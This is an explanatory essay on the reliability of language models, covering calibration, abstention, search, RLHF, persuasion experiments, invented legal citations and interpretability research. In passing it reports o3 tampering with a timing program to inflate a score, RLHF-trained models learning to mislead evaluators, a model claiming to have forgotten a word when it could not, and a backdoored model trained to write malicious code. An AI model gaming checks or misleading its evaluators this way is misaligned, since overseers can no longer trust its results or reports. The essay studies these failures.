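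Wu and colleagues trained the model on mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. They then tested it on SimpleQA without further training. In the table, "ranking" is the probability that a right answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance. "Gap" is roughly the average distance, in percentage points, between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

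| Model | Maths: right | Maths: ranking | Maths: gap | Facts: right | Facts: ranking | Facts: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29% | 72% | 63 | 6% | 56% | 82 |
| Qwen3-4B, right-or-wrong reward | 36% | 79% | 56 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence reward | 40% | 90% | 18 | 6% | 70% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 70% | 43 | 55% | 56% | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 71% | 16 | 44% | 84% | 10 |

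The second and third rows show the effect of the reward. The two models had the same size, training problems and training algorithm, but the one trained with the confidence reward was far better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and it was no less accurate. It also separated them better than GPT-5, which solved many more of the problems. This is strong evidence that a model doesn't need to be large to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, at least in a field it was trained on. The comparison with GPT-5 was slightly uneven, because the researchers trained their own model to state its confidence and only prompted the others to do so.

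The evidence is weaker for factual questions. Training on mathematics improved the small model's judgement on SimpleQA, which suggests that some of the skill carries over. Wu and colleagues describe its calibration on that test as on a par with leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Its calibration gap of 46 points was comparable to Gemini's, but Grok's was 31 points and GPT-5's only 10. A 46-point gap is very large for a model that is right 6% of the time, because it could have done much better by stating 6% confidence on every question.

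In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained four variants of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, three times each, to answer factual questions or abstain at a stated threshold. They found no consistent gains. Each run used only 504 questions on a single machine, so a larger effort might have succeeded. But Wu's team had also failed when it put the threshold in the prompt, which suggests that this rule is hard for models to learn from.

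Terven and colleagues got better results with a separate judge. They left the answering model unchanged and trained a second copy on 8,000 examples to estimate whether each proposed answer was right. They compared it with a simpler filter that used the original model's assessment of its own answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the filter let through answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The judge let through answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. Per 100 questions, each system gave between four and five wrong answers, but the judge gave about 26 right ones and the filter about 16.

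That judge still withheld answers to more than two thirds of the questions. On another question set, NQ-Open, it beat the filter but scored below a system that declined every question, so what it had learned from one set did not transfer reliably to another.

### Looking the answer up

Web search reduces errors by supplying facts the model lacks. The model or the software around it turns the user's question into a search query, a search engine returns pages, and the software adds passages from them to the model's input before the model answers. Many companies do the same with their own documents, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation.

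OpenAI measured the effect on biographies of notable people, using prompts from FActScore, a public benchmark. The percentages below are the shares of claims that were wrong, taken from two charts in the GPT-5 card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | – |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |
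| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search removed about three quarters or more of the errors in every model tested both with and without it. It also eliminated the smaller o4-mini's disadvantage against o3. A small model that can look up facts doesn't need to store as many.

Training made just as much difference. Without search, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors than o3 did with search. OpenAI advertised gpt-5-thinking as making over five times fewer factual errors than o3, but o3 was an unusually weak baseline. The older GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, had an error rate of 5.6% without search, less than a quarter of o3's. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking was only about a third lower than GPT-4o's. OpenAI used o3 itself to list and check the claims, so all of these scores also depend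 on o3.

Search leaves many errors in place on harder questions, because a model can find the right page and still misreport it. In Fan's *HALLUHARD* test, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average failure rate of 30% even with search. A search tool can also fail outright, and a model that expects search results may invent them, as o3 often did. OpenAI's newer models invent results less often. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra to mention that its search tool was unavailable.

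### Calculators, proof checkers and hybrid systems

A model can use software to do arithmetic and logic. GPT-3 got 1,241 × 123 wrong by a factor of ten, but a model that can run a program only has to write the multiplication correctly. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini can run code partway through their reasoning.

Marcus had argued in 2018 for a more ambitious approach, a hybrid that joins neural networks to symbolic systems, which manipulate facts and rules explicitly. The best-known successes are in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry uses a language model to suggest extra points and lines for a diagram and a symbolic program to deduce what follows. Its AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The checker therefore rejects plausible but invalid proofs, the mathematical equivalent of hallucinations. In 2024, AlphaProof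 and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score.

The guarantee covers only what someone has put into formal terms. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and a correct proof of a badly translated problem is a proof of the wrong statement. Most of what people ask a chatbot has no formal version. But a simple symbolic check can help where a reliable list exists, such as looking up a package name in the registry before recommending it.

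Weaker checks can also be cheated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked o3 to make a piece of code run faster. According to the o3 system card, the model successfully tampered with the scoring program in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by replacing the timing functions to record an implausibly short time. Training a model on a program's scores therefore rewards correct answers only to the extent that the program can distinguish them from incorrect ones.

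A model can sometimes check its own work without extra software. In an example that OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 Instant, a user asks whether their solution to √(x+7) = x − 1 is right. The model first answers yes, then substitutes the user's answer, x = 3, into the equation. This gives √10 = 2, which is false, so the model goes back to find the mistake in the algebra. The older model found the same contradiction but wrongly concluded that the equation had no solution.

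### The price of abstaining, and of not abstaining

Every method of abstention throws away some answers that would have been right. The better a system distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, the fewer it loses, which is why the better judge in Terven's experiment could release more answers without releasing more errors. Wu and colleagues instead had the model give its full solution with a confidence for each step, so that doubtful steps are highlighted for the reader to check. After training for this, the 4-billion-parameter model gave a correct step higher confidence than an incorrect one 79% of the time, up from 62%.

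GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026, seldom abstained. Artificial Analysis, quoted by the newsletter writer karozieminski, described it as more likely to answer when it doesn't know. It still had the highest accuracy, 57%, in one set of Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* standings, though hugobowne reports 70.8% for Claude Mythos Preview on the same benchmark. In OpenAI's own test on flagged conversations, karozieminski reports, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because each response contained more claims.

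A modest increase in the length of answers can offset nearly all of the benefit of fewer errors per claim. Suppose an old model makes ten claims per answer, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. About 40% of its answers contain an error. If a new model makes 23% fewer errors per claim but writes between 12 and 13 claims, about 39% of its answers still contain one. The new model is better for someone who wants a single date, but barely better for someone who needs a whole page to be free of mistakes.

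## Are the remaining errors harder for people to notice?

Larger models make fewer errors, but this helps readers less if the remaining errors are more believable. Zhou and colleagues' study doesn't show whether they are, because its published acceptance rates don't separate small models from large ones. The best evidence comes from experiments that mainly vary things other than size, such as post-training and the length and wording of answers.

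### Training a model on human approval

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in post-training. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, the first model can raise its score by producing more of them.

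Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody is trying to make a model deceptive. They used two models with 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions and one to write Python programs. The first read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run it. The evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

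The models barely improved at either task, but evaluators accepted their outputs more often. The table shows how many wrong outputs the evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
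| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

At these rates, a model would have to make at least a third fewer errors after training to keep the number of accepted errors from rising. In the first case, evaluators' verdicts on the trained model's answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

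Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were consistent, and some cited invented statistics. The programming model learned to write code that passed the few tests an evaluator had time to write but failed the full set. Its code was also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on those tests.

When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often. The flawed reward was therefore responsible rather than size, since each model had the same number of parameters throughout. The models were small even for 2024, and people with more time would presumably have caught more mistakes. Software did no better than people, however. A method that reads a network's internal signals had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write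 flawed code, but it was hardly better than chance on the RLHF-trained programming model.

### What users can tell from an answer

A model's internal probabilities contain information about whether an answer is right, but a chatbot's users see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information reaches users by running experiments with 301 people in the United States. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

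When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the exam questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to seeing the models do better could reasonably have expected higher accuracy, but that doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

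In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words, but did not help them spot errors. People were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% of the time with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

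People did respond to wording like "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated a chatbot whose wording reflects its confidence by keeping only the cases in which the two happened to match. In those cases, people estimated the model's accuracy better and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But their own final answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted, and a warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up. Across the exam-question experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

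Such warnings can only be as reliable as the model's confidence in its answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that on realistic factual questions, models are typically more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

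### Persuasion from size and from post-training

The largest experiment on persuasion does compare models of different sizes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position and measured how far people's agreement with that position moved on a 100-point scale. A language model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

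To isolate the effect of size, the team gave identical post-training to open models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The first row of the table shows the result, with size measured by training compute.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, same post-training | +1.8 | Higher |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 points |
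| Choosing the reply that another model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 points |
| Further training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, within chance | +4.9 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 points in the most persuasive models |

Larger models were therefore both more persuasive and more accurate when nothing else changed. One of the two versions of GPT-4o was much less accurate than the other but more persuasive, by a larger margin than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the difference probably comes from OpenAI's post-training. Developers' choices could also outweigh size in their effect on accuracy. In one of the studies, over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were rated inaccurate in fact-checking, about the same share as for an 8-billion-parameter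 Llama model.

False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and the models that made the most claims also got more of them wrong. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt averaged 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

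These results come from models told to win an argument, so they don't show how often people believe an ordinary chatbot's mistakes. People can also change their opinions about policy for reasons other than believing a false claim.

### Accurate and inaccurate claims side by side

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), asked people directly whether they thought they had been misled. It compared recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international tournament. They chose the issues and had paid time to research them. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. After 43 of the debaters practised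 against the AI that had beaten them, they still moved opinions 4.1 points less than the AI did.

The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited some AI replies to human length and speed, checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the AI only tied with the coached debaters.

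People seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were equally linked to people feeling they had learned a lot, and about equally linked to changes of opinion.

Making more claims can cancel out a lower error rate, as with GPT-5.5's longer answers. A model that makes 37 claims per conversation, 5% of them false, states about two falsehoods. A debater who makes five claims would state fewer, even if a third of them were wrong. Some of the AI systems were in fact more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

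Among people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The study didn't compare models by size, so it can't show whether larger models' false claims are harder to spot.

### Answers that blur what a model has judged

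An answer can also mislead without containing an invented fact. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, studied how chatbots answer when a researcher asks whether anyone has already investigated a question. He took 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models' training, and he excluded them from the search results, so the right answer was that the questions were still open.

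Each system first replied as it normally would, then had to answer yes or no in a fresh session with the same evidence. In one case, GPT-6 Sol's ordinary reply began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open", but in the fresh session it answered no and gave a 30% probability that someone had studied the question.

| System | Judged the question open when asked yes or no | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer |
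|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |

A system that always said no would have scored 100% in the middle column, but Astra could tell studied questions from open ones. On a second set that mixed the two, its judgments were 96% accurate, with both kinds weighted equally. The systems were also far clearer about studied questions. When the researcher supplied the paper that answered the question, the systems said so plainly in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers.

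In the blurred answers, the systems usually stated that the question was open but described earlier work as having answered most of it. On the questions from accepted papers, 34 of 43 claims that a cited paper nearly answered the question were wrong, and the systems rejected 31 of those 34 when asked to check the papers separately. Readers would find this kind of error hard to notice because the cited paper exists and is on the right topic, so they have to study it to learn how much of the question it leaves unanswered.

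Zyskind then gave 22 models identical papers to see whether better models had smaller gaps between judgment and answer. Scores on a general capability index correlated with accurate judgments (0.65), but also with larger gaps (0.81). This doesn't show that adding parameters widens the gap, because capability is not the same as size and the models also differ in post-training. The result is still the clearest sign that a model can get better at judging a question while its ordinary answers get worse at conveying that judgment.

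He tested a remedy in which software writes the answer instead of the model. The software puts the model's yes-or-no judgment at the top of a fixed template, followed by what the model found the closest paper leaves unanswered. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. When all six systems were given the same papers, the average rose from 52% to 92%. Telling the models to state their judgment first raised it only to 63%, because they went on to describe the earlier work in the same misleading way. The template can't correct a wrong judgment, and in that test Fable misjudged 18% of the open questions.

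Nobody has tested the effect on real researchers. Other AI models stood in for the readers. When an answer didn't plainly say the question was open, they advised explaining what the project would add to earlier work 84% of the time, compared with 23% when it did. They almost never advised dropping the project. Their reactions to the rebuilt answers were mixed. AI models also graded the answers, and most of the questions came from machine learning, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

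### Invented citations in court

People have missed errors in court filings even when they had strong reason to look for them. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court challenged them, they produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

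*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. It usually excludes mere accusations. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and, according to a company blog by Vaquill (2026), 2,184 by 10 October. Charlotin says in *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (KIOS, 2026), a public radio story, that the problem exists because AI is "just too good — but not perfect".

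Charlotin explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that legal citations follow a fixed format that a model can easily copy. No lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to recognise a fake one is to look it up. In a Louisiana case from the same article, a clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations.

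The number of cases doesn't measure how often models make mistakes. A case enters the database only if someone uses AI for a filing, the model makes an error, the person misses it, the court notices and mentions it, and Charlotin hears of the decision. Suppose that one year people use AI for 10,000 filings, 10% cite an invented case, and courts mention 5% of those. That makes 50 cases. If the next year they use it for 50,000 filings, 4% cite an invented case, and courts mention 10% of those, the count rises to 200 even though the error rate has fallen by more than half.

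The recorded count is certainly too low. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a law blog, notes that many hallucinations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all those they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely reach legal databases. Growing use of AI by people without lawyers also affects the total. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis in which 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves.

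Legal Reader counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But the worldwide number, which had been rising, fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026). Models may have improved, lawyers may have started checking, or courts may be noticing a smaller share of the errors. In the analysis that Legal Reader cites, 53% of 3,609 errors were invented cases, which anyone can expose with a quick search. Another 26% were false descriptions of real cases, which can be detected only by reading the case. In Fan and colleagues' tests, web search removed most invented sources but left many misreported ones. If legal tools are changing in the same way, the errors that remain in filings are the ones least likely to be noticed and added to Charlotin's list.

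## Are larger models harder to understand?

A law clerk can discover that a citation is false by looking it up, but to learn why the model produced it, researchers have to examine the network itself. In the few studies that compared models of different sizes from the same family, the researchers' methods explained less of the larger models. But small networks are hard to understand too, and some methods have worked surprisingly well on very large ones.

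### Why a network is opaque at any size

For each token, every neuron in a network computes a number, called its activation, and passes it on. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a single concept is often spread over many neurons, so people can't read the network by matching each neuron to one concept.

The leading explanation is called superposition. A network can represent each concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations, and this lets it represent more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a network has just two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and uses them for three concepts:

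| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Program code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row and adds the results. If the text contains only a date, the check for dates gives 1 and the checks for French and code each give −0.5, so the results show which concept is present. If the text contains a date in French, the checks for dates and French each give 0.5, and the check for code gives −1. The arrangement works only because most concepts are absent from most text. If all three concepts occur at once, the activations cancel out and the information is lost.

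Someone watching only the first neuron would see it rise for dates and fall for both French and code, and would struggle to say what it was for. A real network has thousands of neurons per layer, which leaves room for a vast number of directions that barely interfere with each other. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) call superposition a useful theory but say that researchers haven't tested it much.

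Small language models are also hard to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) includes a test of Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters, 2,500 times fewer than GPT-3. Most individual parameters in Pythia-70m had no explanation that a person could use. A larger model has even more neurons, layers and concepts to interpret.

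### Explaining neurons one at a time

People used to work out what a neuron does by looking through the text that activates it, which takes too long for a network with billions of parameters. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described a way to automate this. OpenAI applied it to all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

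Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes. The researchers ran 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 and selected the 20 that activated a given neuron most strongly. GPT-4 read these and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A language model then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other text. The explanation's score was usually the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect explanation would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

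Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI described most of these neurons as not very interesting. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. In the tenth layer, the average score for single neurons was 0.147. It rose to 0.718 when the researchers searched for combinations of neurons that were easy to explain. We would expect this rise if superposition occurs, because it makes a single neuron the wrong unit to explain.

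The researchers also varied the size of the model whose neurons they were explaining. Atkinson and Feucht write that the scores "plummet" as that model grows. OpenAI suggested that this might be because later layers are harder to explain.

A high-scoring explanation of a neuron can still be wrong. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, recall a neuron that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation that it responds to the word "stop" scored well, although the neuron ignored most other uses of the word. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the neurons affected the model's behaviour as the explanations claimed.

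The fall in scores supports the critics only weakly. The method did badly at every size, so its failure on larger models doesn't show how a better method would do on them.

### Tracing one skill through Chinchilla

Another approach starts with something the model can do and looks for the components responsible, called a circuit. A well-known early study used a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, which is 600 times larger.

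Researchers studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The model has to work out which answer is right and then find the letter next to it. The table shows how often three sizes of Chinchilla picked the right answer to MMLU exam questions when scored on the answer's letter and when scored on its text. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Parameters | Scored on the letter | Scored on the text |
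|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle model had some of the knowledge but couldn't match it to a letter. Researchers therefore can't study that skill in the smaller Chinchilla models, which lack it. Size adds to the work partly because a larger model does more things that need explaining, which has little to do with the number of parameters.

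Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with one block of neurons and 64 attention heads, which move information from one token to another. That makes 5,200 components. Each contributes to the final score of every possible next token, so the researchers could calculate how much each one directly raised the score of the right letter. On average over 128 questions, 45 components (fewer than 1%) supplied 80% of the positive contributions.

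The researchers checked this with a technique called activation patching. They ran the model on two questions with different right answers and copied the activations of those 45 components from the second run into the first. The model then mostly gave the answer to the second question, so the components carried the information about which letter was right.

Finding the components was easier than explaining them. Some attention heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these heads track a position in a list, such as "the third item". If so, they should work equally well with other labels. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, a simplified version of the heads based on this idea recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did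 poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. So the heads respond partly to position and partly to the letters A to D.

Other results remained unexplained. For example, the two components with the largest direct effects mattered much less when the researchers patched them individually, perhaps because later parts of the network compensated. The study also did not examine how Chinchilla knows the answers, which matters more to anyone worried about false statements. The study is good evidence that tools developed on tiny models can locate a circuit in a large one, but much weaker evidence that people can then fully describe what the circuit does.

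### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions rather than neurons, researchers can find the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network. As a language model processes a token, it keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Researchers record this state at one layer for many tokens, then train the autoencoder to rebuild each recorded state from a small number of parts.

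Call the recorded state x. The autoencoder computes an activation for each of its features, often millions of them, and then adds the features' directions together in proportion to those activations:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, x̂ is the rebuilt state, and training sets w, b, c and d. The training penalty is:

|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

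The first part grows as the rebuilt state differs more from the real one. The second part grows with every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then read the text on which a feature is most active, name the feature, and test the name by raising or lowering the feature's activation while the model writes.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three such autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature was active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Other features responded to sarcasm, secrecy or errors in code.

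In one of their tests, a user told Claude to forget a word. Claude normally claimed that it had, which was false because a model of this design can't forget a word on request. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers forced that feature to twice its usual maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Forcing up a feature for honesty also produced an accurate answer.

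Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the internal state, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Many features were useless because they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The table includes the autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 at OpenAI in the same year. The last column is calculated from the other two.

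| Model | Features | Never active | Usable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in that one layer. The rarer a concept was, the larger the autoencoder had to be to have a dedicated feature for it. With the methods of 2024, finding all the features in all the layers would have taken much more computing power than it took to train Claude 3 Sonnet.

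Gao and colleagues measured the effect of the missing part by running GPT-4 with the autoencoder's rebuilt state in place of the real one and recording how much worse it predicted text. By a common measure, the rebuilt state preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But that measure compares it with wiping the state completely, which ruins a model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. The researchers preferred to estimate how much pre-training compute a model with the same loss would have needed, which was 10% of GPT-4's.

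The two figures are compatible because large differences in compute correspond to small differences in loss. On the corrected Chinchilla formula, training with a tenth of Chinchilla's compute would have raised the loss only from 1.97 to about 2.05. Yet a difference of that size separates one generation of models from the next. The autoencoder lost the equivalent of what GPT-4 had gained from the last 90% of its pre-training compute.

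The study also contains the best direct test of the critics' claim. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on a series of OpenAI models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With the number of active features per token fixed at 32, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction accuracy, and their reconstruction error fell more slowly as the autoencoders grew. The difficulty remained even though the researchers worked at OpenAI and had full access to the models.

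A likely reason is that larger models have learned more concepts, many of them rare, which makes a complete explanation harder. The result is about how much a method captures for a given effort, and it doesn't mean that any single feature of a large model is harder to interpret. Larger autoencoders generally gave better features by the study's measures.

### From features to steps of reasoning

A list of active features doesn't explain how one leads to another. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs, which trace these connections for a single prompt. They replaced the model's blocks of neurons with sparse features, much like those of an autoencoder, and calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. Then they removed the weak connections, drew the rest as a diagram, and tested the diagram by suppressing features in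 the original model.

Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They used the same method to show how recognising a name can switch off a Claude model's refusal to answer.

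The researchers reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graph covered only part of the computation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and the connections between features are too noisy to interpret across all text at once, so researchers have to start again with each prompt. A method that works on a quarter of prompts is useful for investigating particular failures, but it is far from reliably detecting most problems, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to be possible by 2027.

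A later method identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, without aiming for completeness. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic calculate how a tiny change in the internal state at one layer would alter the model's chance of producing each token, immediately or later. They average this over a thousand prompts to find what the state generally disposes the model to say. For a new prompt, the method produces a ranked list of words for every layer and token.

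When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lists contained "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other tests, the lists showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or identified a test scenario as "fake". For a model that Anthropic had trained to write malicious code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick".

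These words belong to a small part of what the network represents. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed that part, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it did poorly at complex reasoning. The method can't list the features outside that part, which are most of them. It also gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers and misses concepts that take more than one token to express. But the part it does read seems to be what a model uses for deliberate reasoning, which is often what people want explained. If that holds for larger models, a useful explanation wouldn't have to cover every feature, and the effort of finding them all would matter less.

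### Using larger models as interpreters

Larger models may also provide better tools for understanding models. The features need names, and there are too many for people to name them all. At one minute each, one person would need about a hundred working years to name the 12 million usable features in the largest Claude autoencoder. Better language models should do this work better.

In OpenAI's 2023 neuron study, explanations improved slowly as the model writing them became more capable, and GPT-4 still explained neurons less well than people did. Explanation scores fell much faster as the model under study grew, so larger models added more difficulty than they removed at that time. The models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so the balance could have changed, but confirming that would need a new comparison.

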